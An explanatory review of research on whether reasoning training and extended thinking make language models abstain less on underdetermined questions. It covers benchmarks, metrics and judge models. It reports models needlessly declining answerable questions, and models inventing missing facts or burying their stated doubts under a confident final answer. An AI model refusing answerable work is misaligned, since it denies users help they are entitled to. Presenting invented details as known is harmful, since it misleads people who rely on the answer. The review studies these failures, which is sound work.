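# Does extended reasoning make language models less willing to say that a question cannot be answered?

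## What is an underdetermined question, and how is a model's willingness to say so measured?

Some questions that people ask large language models have no single answer given the information available. The model should then abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer by replying "I don't know", naming what is missing or asking for it. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, which has made the models much better at mathematics and programming. Several research groups have asked whether this training also makes models less likely to abstain and more likely to make up the missing information.

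*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A dog has a prescription for prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a 4 kg terrier would get 20 mg and a 30 kg retriever would get 150 mg. The question doesn't state the weight, and no amount of reasoning about steroids can supply it. A model could assume the average weight of dogs, but this dog may weigh much more or less.

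*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) defines this situation exactly. A problem consists of variables, constraints that link them, values for some of the variables, and a target variable to solve for. It is underspecified if and only if the constraints and the given values together do not determine the target. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. That gives *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, but nothing determines *x*₀. Asking the user for *x*₀ would be enough to make the problem solvable, as asking for the dog's weight would be in her case.

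### Kinds of unanswerable question

A question is underdetermined when several answers fit it equally well. This can happen because a condition is missing, as with the dog and the eggs. Reasoning cannot supply the missing value, but it can reveal the gap, because a model that works backwards from the dose, for instance, ought to notice that it needs a weight. For example, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) shows a reasoning model's response to a problem that asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. The result is 0 if ⊗ is multiplication and −6 if it is subtraction. The model's reasoning soon turned to the missing definition, and its final answer was "I don't know".

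Reasoning can also show that a value that seems to be missing can be worked out from the others. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the mistake this would prevent, in which a model flags a number as missing even though it can be calculated from a proportion stated in the problem. So even before looking at any data, there is a decent case that more reasoning should help models find real gaps and rule out false ones.

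The other kind of underdetermined question is one whose intent is ambiguous. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out. The question could refer to the 1967 film or the 2006 one, and each reading has an answer. According to Li and colleagues, an ambiguous question can be translated into several formal problems, each solvable, while an underspecified question becomes a problem that can't be solved without more information. Extended reasoning might help with ambiguity by letting the model list the readings, then ask which one the user meant or answer them all.

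Not knowing a fact is different from facing an underdetermined question, because the question does have an answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on additions to the video game Minecraft that appeared after a cut-off date. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer, 4, is on the current wiki, but the page dates from July 2025, so a model trained on earlier text could not have learned it. More thinking may help a model recall a half-remembered fact or consider that the item may be newer than its training data. If the fact is in neither the model's weights nor the documents supplied with the question, more thinking can only produce more candidate answers.

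Other questions rest on a false premise, such as AbstentionBench's example of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. Reasoning can help here, because the model can check the premise against what it has learned about leopards. The best response is also a definite claim (leopards have no wings), so these questions are awkward to score alongside the rest.

Finally, some questions have no known answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from questions with missing conditions by asking whether more detail would help. A model can work out the dose once it is told the dog's weight, but no added detail would let it know the results of the next decade's elections. Thinking helps only with recognising what sort of question it is. A question labelled unanswerable can also become answerable later, as when somebody solves the problem.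 Kirichenko and colleagues add two further groups, subjective questions and questions whose answers have gone out of date since training, and they warn that their groups overlap.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) interprets each of these failures, in which a model answers when it should abstain, as an answer to a different question. When the owner asked about her dog, for example, the model gave a dose for a dog whose weight it had assumed.

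Refusals on safety grounds are a separate subject. A request for instructions on picking a front-door lock has a definite answer, and missing information is not the reason to withhold it. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes such refusals alongside abstention caused by the query or by gaps in the model's knowledge, but Kirichenko and colleagues leave such requests out of their benchmark. Including them would also inflate models' scores. In tests by Itai and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request in the test set before any intervention, and a model can do that by learning which topics to avoid.

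### What "extended reasoning" refers to

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. Researchers measure its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow requests, usually on example responses and then on data about which responses people prefer. It can write a chain of thought on request. A reasoning model is trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering.

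Much of that further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named RLVR. In the older method, a second model estimates how much people would like each response, and that estimate is the reward. RLVR replaces the second model with a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final number with the answer key or running code against tests. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from how it behaved before this training.

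*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the process in detail. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the report, depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to one question, here 16, and scores each against the group:

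*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, the other 12 get 0, and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. The reward did not favor longer responses, but the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

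Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. Developers train a smaller model to imitate reasoning texts written by a strong model. DeepSeek released several such models. A distilled model can learn to produce long chains of thought without any RLVR of its own, so its behaviour may not be an effect of RLVR.

With these terms in hand, "extended reasoning" can mean three different things, and an experiment on one does not automatically bear on the others.

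- **Reasoning training.** Researchers compare a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model it grew out of. The two have different weights, and anything in the extra training could explain a difference between them.
- **Thinking mode.** Some models have a switch. In the models of the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a flag in the prompt turns the chain of thought on or off, and when it is off the thinking block stays empty. The weights are the same either way. They are also weights that have already been through reasoning training, so comparing the two modes cannot show what that training did.
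- **Reasoning budget.** Thinking stays on, and researchers vary how many tokens the model may spend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted the chain of thought at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made the model give its final answer. Some commercial models offer an effort setting instead, whose inner workings the company may not disclose.

A reasoning budget sets a maximum, and a model may stop well short of it. To end the reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer", which could itself make a model more likely to give an answer.

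Reasoning training could make a model abstain less often, even if turning on thinking in the trained model makes it abstain more often.

### Recall, precision and the model that always abstains

The main measure in this research is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model can score 100% on recall by abstaining on every question, so three other measures check for unnecessary abstention. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, and the attempt rate is the share of answerable questions it tries to answer, so the two add up to 100%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

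Take a test with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, which is the size of DECLINECRAFT, and three models with invented results:

| | Bold model | Cautious model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on the 300 unanswerable | 150 | 270 | 300 |
| Abstentions on the 700 answerable | 35 | 280 | 700 |
| Abstention recall | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | 81% | 49% | 30% |
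| Over-abstention rate | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Attempt rate | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The last model has perfect recall but is useless. F1 reflects this, but it also ranks the cautious model slightly above the bold one, even though the cautious model declines to answer two in five answerable questions. Most users would probably disagree with that ranking.

Real models do something close to this. When Thakur and colleagues prompted models to answer only from a supplied passage, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones.

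Another problem with precision is that it depends on the mix of questions. If the bold model is given 1,000 questions, of which only 10 are unanswerable, and abstains at the same rates as before, it abstains correctly on 5 and needlessly on about 50. Its precision falls from 81% to about 9%, while its recall and over-abstention stay the same.

"Recall" has two definitions. AbstentionBench uses the one above. Wen and colleagues also include in the denominator the answerable questions that the model got wrong, presumably because they think it should have abstained on those too. If the bold model answers 140 answerable questions incorrectly, its recall is 150 / (140 + 150 + 150), or 34%, under their formula and 50% under AbstentionBench's.

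The term "hallucination rate" is used even more loosely. *PhantomBench* (2026) defines it as the share of queries that get anything other than an abstention, which equals 100% minus recall when every question is unanswerable. Other tests divide wrong answers by a different total, so the rate means little unless the denominator is given.

### How a judge model labels a response

All of these figures depend on deciding whether each response is an abstention. Searching for fixed phrases works badly because models decline in so many ways. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which presents a method for training models to output the literal word "Abstain", notes that searching for that word would be unfair to ordinary models that abstain in a full sentence. So most studies use a second language model as a judge, which receives the question, the response and written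 guidelines, and outputs a label.

The AbstentionBench judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, which replies "Yes" or "No". By default it is given only the final answer, without the chain of thought. It matched human labels 88% of the time and missed about one abstention in six. If such errors are equally likely for every model, they shrink the measured gap between two models and cannot create one. It is unclear whether they are equally likely, because the human-labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Neither is a reasoning model, so the 88% is weak evidence of how accurately the judge classifies a reasoning model's answers. The judge's prompt also includes the benchmark's own label for whether the model should have abstained, which is a strange thing to show a judge, even with the prompt's warning that the label can be noisy.

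Other validations look better. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with software tools, the judge disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 items, each time labelling a response as an abstention when the humans did not. This was after the judge had been revised, as an early version failed to recognise cases where the model blocked the problematic step and completed the safe ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three judge models agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention labels on average, though judges can agree on a wrong label.

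The judge's guidelines probably matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a model tells the dog's owner to give 50 mg, assuming the dog weighs about 10 kg. AbstentionBench's guidelines count a sufficiently clear caveat as abstention, so this response could well count. Thakur and colleagues instruct their judge to label a response as an answer if it answers the question, "even if it adds caveats". If a model switched from plain "I don't know" to hedged guesses, its measured abstention rate could stay the same under AbstentionBench's guidelines but drop sharply under those of Thakur and colleagues.

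Premise denial, the unsupported assertion that something named in the question does not exist or is false, causes even more trouble. Asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, which is an abstention. Llama 3.3 70B gave a figure of 8 points, which is confabulation, an invented fact presented as known. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, denied the premise, saying that the item was not recognised in the game and would therefore provide 0 points. Denial is the correct response to a question about winged leopards, because the model has good grounds for it, but its only grounds for denying copper horse armor are that the item is absent from older text.

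Thakur and colleagues argue that such a denial shows no recognition of a gap in knowledge, and their main, strict rule does not count it as an abstention. They also report results under a lenient rule that does. With no documents supplied, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, averaged over 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, is 17.1% under the strict rule and 49.5% under the lenient one. The apparent effect of thinking also depends on the rule. Under the strict rule, switching thinking on significantly lowered the abstention rate for 8 of 13 models and raised it for none. Under the lenient rule, it lowered the rate for 3 and raised it for 5, with an average increase of 1.9 percentage points.

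## Does training a model to reason make it abstain less?

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, each with an instruction-tuned relative, and both reasoning models abstained far less often. A 2026 comparison of six pairs also found less abstention in the reasoning models. Neither experiment shows that long reasoning itself causes the difference.

### How AbstentionBench makes questions unanswerable

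Kirichenko and colleagues searched the literature on abstention and uncertainty, reviewed 82 datasets and settled on 20. Together these hold more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. The questions fall into six scenarios:

- **Answer unknown:** which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
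- **Stale:** the current audience score of a television series whose latest season came out after the model's training.
- **Subjective:** who the most innovative contemporary inventor is.
- **Underspecified intent:** when "we" last missed the NCAA basketball tournament, with no team named.
- **Underspecified context:** which of two students, Betty and James, wants to major in science or engineering, when the prompt says only that a counselor was advising them.

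OLMo 7B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, answered that it was Betty. It supported this answer with a quotation about her plans to study computer science, but the prompt contains no such quotation. So models could invent missing context without any training in long reasoning, though whether that training makes them do it more is still an open question.

Few of the existing datasets involved hard reasoning, so Kirichenko and colleagues made three more from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and three mathematics subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They used a text-matching rule to select problems that give context before the final question, and included each one in the benchmark twice, once in full and once with everything before the question deleted. A fourth set, UMWP, consists of word problems that other researchers had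 already altered to make them unanswerable.

One of the MMLU items shows what the deletion does. All that remains is a question about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground, followed by four options. If the foot of the ladder is *x* meters from the wall and the top is *y* meters up, then *x*² + *y*² = *L*², where *L* is the ladder's length. It follows that

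speed of the top = (*x* / *y*) × speed of the foot

The question gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. If the ladder is 9 meters long, *x* is 6√2 and the top moves 2√2 times as fast as the foot. A foot speed of 2 meters per second then gives 4√2, which is option C, while 3 gives option B and 6 gives option A.

Deleting the whole context removes much more information than a user leaves out by forgetting one number, so these questions should be easy to recognise as unanswerable. But the original problems are public, and a model that had one in its training data might supply the missing context from memory.

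### The two matched pairs

The first pair is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which DeepSeek made from it. The second is Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and s1.1 32B, a reasoning model that academic researchers made from it. These are the averages over all the datasets:

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
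| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Abstention recall was 20 percentage points lower for the reasoning model in one pair and 28 points lower in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points. The reasoning models correctly abstained about 35% less often than the instruction-tuned models.

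Reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points, but on some of the datasets the reasoning model abstained less without answering more accurately. Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97% of the solvable problems in GSM8K and UMWP correctly. The DeepSeek model did slightly worse on the solvable problems in both datasets and also abstained less on the unsolvable ones.

Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, and F1 fell along with recall, so the instruction-tuned models did not get their higher recall by declining every question.

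### Doubt in the reasoning, a definite answer at the end

When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the chain of thought along with the final answer, measured recall went up, because the reasoning contained doubts that the answers left out.

On the ladder question, for example, the s1.1 model soon wrote that the problem gave no length for the ladder and that perhaps "the user forgot to include the ladder's length". It tried 5 meters because that is common in textbook problems, then wrote that the rate of movement was missing too. It then worked backwards from the options, trying other lengths to see whether any fitted. Its final answer was option B, with no mention of the missing information.

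This makes it unlikely that the model failed to see the gap. But precision fell when the judge read the reasoning, especially for s1.1, whose developers designed it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A model trained to question itself will also express doubt about problems it can solve, so a judge that counts every doubt as an abstention will wrongly record abstentions on those problems.

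### Which stage of training does the damage?

Comparing two finished models cannot establish which part of training changed the behaviour, so Kirichenko and colleagues used the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. Training starts from a Llama 3.1 base model, which has only learned to predict text. The stages are supervised tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

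| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention. Abstention fell at both model sizes, but only by 2 points in the small model and 1 in the large one, after preference tuning had added 10 points at each size. These changes are small enough that the test is worth repeating with fresh samples before drawing much from them. Tülu's RLVR also doesn't train the model to write thousands of tokens before answering, so the comparison tests the effect of the reward without long reasoning.

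Recall on underspecified contexts, such as the ladder with no length, dropped sharply during supervised tuning, before any RLVR. This drop was larger than the change in the average, and it matters more for underdetermined questions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the tuning data contained few questions with missing context. A model that sees thousands of questions, each followed by an answer, may well learn to follow a question with an answer.

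Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not comply with. AbstentionBench tests models on other CoCoNot questions, which cover false premises, unknown answers and several other scenarios, but not underspecified contexts. So the later gains in scenarios other than underspecified contexts may partly reflect training on similar questions.

The choice of training recipe made more difference than the RLVR stage. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, but its recall is 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu model.

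*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also found that Tülu's later training stages barely changed how often it abstained on answerable questions. The prompt told models to abstain if they had less than a 75% chance of being right. Tülu 3 8B abstained on 5–6% of 1,000 trivia questions across its three stages. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which was trained with a different recipe, abstained on between 48% and 70%.

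Confidence, by contrast, changes substantially during ordinary post-training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The Llama 3.1 8B base model made 38 such errors, and the Instruct version made 596. Across five model families, these errors increased 10- to 35-fold. In a Llama model tracked through the separate training stages, supervised tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference tuning then widened the probability gap between the top answer and the others.

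These are probabilities inside the model, not statements to a user, so they don't measure abstention. A model can say "I don't know" more often and still assign higher probability to its wrong answers. But the probabilities do suggest that an instruction-tuned model has lost some of its original ability to represent uncertainty before it is trained to reason, which makes it a poor substitute for a model that still has that ability.

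### Do the two pairs isolate reasoning?

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that comparing a model with its parent removes differences in architecture and original training text, but the comparison does not separate the effect of learning to reason from the other effects of the extra training.

Both reasoning models in the pairs were distilled, with no reinforcement learning, so they provide little direct evidence about the effect of RLVR. If nearly all the reasoning they imitated ended in a definite answer, imitation alone could have taught them to give one, regardless of how long the reasoning was. The comparison lacks a control model tuned on the same problems with short solutions. If that model also stopped abstaining, the cause would be training on solvable problems, or the general tendency of new training to weaken previously learned behavior.

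*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites the "Hallucination Tax" experiment as evidence that direct reinforcement learning can also lead models to invent missing conditions. These pairs are therefore not the only reason to worry about RLVR.

The test conditions also differed within each pair. The reasoning models had 4,000 tokens to think before the inserted words "Final Answer" made them respond, and the instruction-tuned models had no such cue. In one published failure on a GPQA question, s1.1's reasoning breaks off mid-sentence while discussing how cells transport proteins, and the model then picks an option. With more tokens, it might have concluded that the question made no sense without its context, since it had already written that the question wasn't entirely clear.

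The cut-off cannot explain the whole loss, though. The DeepSeek model's recall also fell significantly on GSM8K and UMWP, where it usually finished reasoning long before the limit, often within 512 tokens. The inserted cue remains a possible cause of those drops.

Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation for the gap, since it agreed with people 88% of the time. In the human-labelled sample, it missed one in six abstentions. If it missed the same share of the instruction-tuned model's abstentions, never mistook an answer for an abstention, and the two Llama-based models really abstained equally often, it would have had to miss about 42% of the DeepSeek model's abstentions to produce the measured gap. For s1.1 the figure would be about 50%. Such uneven errors are possible if reasoning models phrase their abstentions strangely, but it would be surprising if they accounted for the full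 20 to 28 points.

### Six more pairs

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They let models write up to 10,000 tokens and used a larger judge, Qwen3-30B, but gave it almost the same instructions as AbstentionBench does. Half of the test came from AbstentionBench and half from QuestBench, where the unanswerable version of a word problem lacks a single value, which is closer to what a forgetful user might send.

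Their pairs came from six families:

- Qwen3-4B-2507
- Qwen3-32B
- Olmo 3.1 32B
- Falcon-H1-7B
- Phi-4-mini
- DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, compared with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

The prompt told every model to stop reasoning immediately and abstain if the task did not contain enough information, and otherwise to answer as soon as possible. This favored abstention about as much as a prompt reasonably can, but the reasoning models still did worse on unanswerable questions. They also did worse than 83 human participants, though the people had an easier task because they had seen examples and had a button marked "Not definitively answerable".

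Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to whether each response was right, meaning that the model either answered an answerable question correctly or abstained on an unanswerable one. The gap in performance between answering and abstaining was larger in the reasoning models, with a coefficient of 1.67 (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80), or a factor of about 5.3 on the odds scale.

However, the gap can also widen because accuracy on answerable questions rises. In a made-up example, an instruction-tuned model answers 60% of answerable questions correctly and abstains on 80% of unanswerable ones. If reasoning training raises the 60% to 89% and leaves the 80% unchanged, the coefficient is about 1.67, even though abstention has not fallen. Tsvilodub and colleagues do report worse abstention by the reasoning models, but their coefficient of 1.67 combines that loss with the gain in accuracy,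 so it does not estimate how much abstention fell.

The result also varies more across model families than the narrow interval suggests. As a group, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. The instruction-tuned group's result is due mainly to four of the six pairs. The regression allows overall performance to differ between families but assumes that reasoning training affects them all equally. The interval is therefore narrow because there were many responses, and it is a poor guide to how a seventh family would behave.

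Tsvilodub and colleagues call the gap "a consequence of the reasoning fine-tuning". For at least three of the pairs this is too strong:

- **Qwen3-32B** has a thinking switch, so its two variants are presumably one model in two modes, which would make this pair a test of thinking mode.
- **The 8B DeepSeek model** did not grow out of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. DeepSeek built it on the Llama 3.1 base model, which never had Meta's instruction tuning. In AbstentionBench that base model has a recall of 44% and the Instruct version 66%, so the reasoning model may abstain less because it missed the stage that taught its relative to abstain.
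- **The Olmo instruct model** has had reasoning training itself. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which traces the Olmo 3 checkpoints, all the models first learn from the reasoning version of the supervised data, and the Instruct models then go through further supervised tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) adds that at the 7B size the Instruct and Think branches end with the same reinforcement learning stage. The reasoning data there includes about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

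If the Olmo instruct model abstains more than the Think model, it probably learned to do so after training on the reasoning data. That would be fairly good news, since it would mean later training can restore abstention.

A prompt that invites abstention can also make models abstain needlessly. In Moon's experiment, adding one line that told models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. All the questions were answerable, and the models got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer, so many of the new abstentions must have been on questions they could have answered correctly.

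Moon's 12 checkpoints were instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, much like the smaller models in the six pairs. If the models in the pairs responded to their prompt similarly, they would have scored well on unanswerable questions and lost points on answerable ones, which matches what Tsvilodub and colleagues found. Part of the gap could then come from instruction-tuned models abstaining too readily when the prompt invites them to. Publishing the over-abstention rate for each pair would settle whether it does.

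### Results that point the other way

The results for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, count against the claim that reasoning training destroys abstention. Its average abstention recall in AbstentionBench is 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's and slightly below GPT-4o's 69%. Its accuracy is 80%, compared with GPT-4o's 75%. On problems with their context deleted, o1 at its default setting abstained on 95% of GSM8K items, 78% of GPQA items and 70% of MMLU items, compared with 91%, 53% and 70% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

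OpenAI has not published an instruction-tuned parent for o1, so nobody outside the company can say how training changed its abstention. Its score might have been higher before that training. But a reasoning model can evidently score as high as ordinary models, so the two distilled models' low scores are not an inevitable result of learning to reason.

Reasoning models also differ a good deal in how well they abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that Qwen3 models generally abstained better than the other reasoning models it tested, and that larger ones tended to do better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect among Llama's instruction-tuned models. If both findings hold, greater size may improve abstention in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones, though the tests used different questions.

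*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct checkpoints from successive training stages by checking the individual claims in their responses against evidence. Preference tuning increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. The test covered factual writing by a model that doesn't reason at length, so it is only indirect evidence about underdetermined questions. Still, it counts against the idea that rewarding checkable answers always makes a model less careful.

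More direct evidence comes from Tsvilodub and colleagues, who used GRPO to train four reasoning models further. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstention counted as the correct response to those. Abstention recall rose in all four model families, even when the reward depended only on correctness and did not limit reasoning length. With that reward, the chains of thought on unanswerable questions stayed almost as long as before, averaging 1,170 tokens, down from 1,261.

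## With the same weights, does thinking longer reduce abstention?

Thinking longer usually reduces abstention, though the answer depends on whether a flat denial counts as abstention. In the largest test, which uses questions about a video game, switching thinking on lowered abstention recall for most models when they answered from memory. When the models also had documents to read, five of the six Qwen3 models abstained more with thinking on, while all seven other models abstained less.

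### What fixed weights rule out

Comparing one model's answers to the same questions with and without thinking rules out differences in training as an explanation for any gap, which comparing the matched pairs could not do. It also removes the need to work out which model was derived from which.

The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking length. Developers train a switchable model on examples of both modes, so the switch may change the style of answering as well as the length. If the examples without thinking contained more admissions of ignorance, switching thinking on would reduce abstention even if the thinking itself had no effect. A test that varies the thinking budget avoids this problem because thinking stays on throughout. But a model cut off in the middle of its reasoning may not behave like one that finished early by itself.

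### Cutting the reasoning short

Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1 with five reasoning limits, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, on the four mathematics and science sets in AbstentionBench. Accuracy on the answerable problems rose with the limit. Abstention recall fell on UMWP, a set of altered word problems. It did not improve on GSM8K with the whole context deleted, where extra thinking may have made little difference because it was already obvious that information was missing. The same trend appeared when they sampled the model's responses with more randomness.

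The researchers repeated the test on the DeepSeek model distilled into Llama 70B. On the GPQA and MMLU questions, higher limits generally brought higher accuracy and lower recall, as with s1.1. On GSM8K and UMWP, the model usually stopped early, so raising the limit hardly changed how long it reasoned, and those two sets are weak tests of the effect of longer reasoning. The model also often kept reasoning past the marker meant to end it, unless the researchers added a phrase that announced the final answer.

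The fall in recall has at least two possible explanations. The extra thinking may lead the model away from abstaining. In the ladder problem, for instance, a smaller budget might have stopped s1.1 at its early doubt about the missing length. Or a model cut off after 512 tokens may not have worked out an answer yet, so it abstains more often, including on problems it could have solved. The lower accuracy at the short limits fits both explanations. The over-abstention rate at each limit would help to separate them. If that rate also falls as the limit rises, at least part of the fall in recall occurs simply because the model has had time to reach an answer.

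OpenAI's o1 has an effort setting in place of a token limit. These are its recall figures on the questions with deleted context:

| Effort | GPQA | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium (default) | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

On the two mathematics sets, the setting made a difference of at most 3 points. On GPQA, recall rose by 15 points from low to medium effort and then fell by 18, so it did not decline steadily as effort increased. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions before any filtering, so some of this variation is probably chance. Even if the pattern is real, it is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the setting changes.

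The evidence on reasoning budgets therefore covers only three models, all old by the standards of late 2026. The two distilled models show a similar trend, and the closed model does not.

### Questions about things the models could not have read

Thakur and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of thinking modes with DECLINECRAFT, which they built from the history of a Minecraft wiki. Models could search only 2,642 pages, as they stood on 31 March 2025. Another 170 pages, created between April 2025 and September 2026, supplied facts for the unanswerable questions.

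The language model Qwen3.5 122B wrote the questions. It started with a scene of under 30 words from a player's point of view, based on the old pages. For an unanswerable question, a search program then found the five passages in the new pages that most resembled the scene, and one was chosen at random. Qwen listed facts in that passage that were missing from similar old passages and wrote a question whose answer was one of those facts. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, discarded any of these questions that the old pages answered. The researchers also read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 that made no sense, such as one about a creeper attacking with a diamond sword.

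The scenes matter because they surround the unknown item with familiar things. In the copper horse armor question, the player is riding across the plains and charging a jump over a fence gate, and the old pages cover horses, jumping and other kinds of horse armor. When the researchers removed the scenes and gave ten models the bare questions with documents, average recall rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Real users tend to say what they are doing when they ask for help, so the version with scenes is probably more realistic.

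The researchers rejected questions containing words such as "new" or "recently" to keep models from recognising unanswerable questions by their wording alone. A simple classifier given only the phrasing could then barely tell answerable from unanswerable questions, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.80 when the names of the items were included, which is appropriate because an unfamiliar name is the clue a model should notice.

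These questions test missing knowledge, unlike the question about the dog's dose, which is underdetermined. Some of the answers are also easy to guess. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends in June 2024, scored 19.8% on the unanswerable questions without any documents. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to correct guesses based on older rules of the game. For instance, if iron tools accept a certain enchantment, copper tools probably do too. They want a model to abstain even when it can make such a guess, since the guess could be wrong. This standard is defensible, but it counts some sensible inferences as failures, and a model that thinks for longer may well make more such inferences.

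### Answering from memory

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of which have a thinking switch, and allowed up to 16,000 tokens per response. They instructed each model to say that it did not know the answer if its own knowledge didn't contain it. Without documents, turning thinking on significantly lowered recall in 8 of the 13 models and significantly raised it in none. The average drop across all 13 was 14 percentage points.

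The results vary a lot around the averages. The table shows results for seven of the 13 models, first with thinking off and then with thinking on.

| Model | Recall, from memory | Attempt rate, from memory | Recall, with documents | Attempt rate, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 7% | 70% → 96% | 88% → 74% | 79% → 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6% → 7% | 95% → 93% | 83% → 65% | 96% → 96% |
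| GLM-4.5-Air | 17% → 3% | 98% → 97% | 58% → 53% | 98% → 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% → 22% | 92% → 85% | 35% → 63% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49% → 11% | 77% → 89% | 45% → 61% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% → 22% | 87% → 87% | 52% → 58% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2% → 1% | 97% → 98% | 36% → 16% | 99% → 100% |

Qwen3 235B is the clearest case of harm from thinking. With thinking on, it abstained on about half as many unanswerable questions as with thinking off. It attempted the same share of answerable questions in both modes, and its accuracy on them fell slightly, from 24.1% to 23.3%.

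Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in abstention, but its accuracy also rose from 23.8% to 38.5%. It declined three in ten of the answerable questions without thinking and attempted nearly all of them with it. Thinking seems to have both helped the model recall facts it had learned and made it more likely to answer when it had not learned them. Whether this is better overall depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

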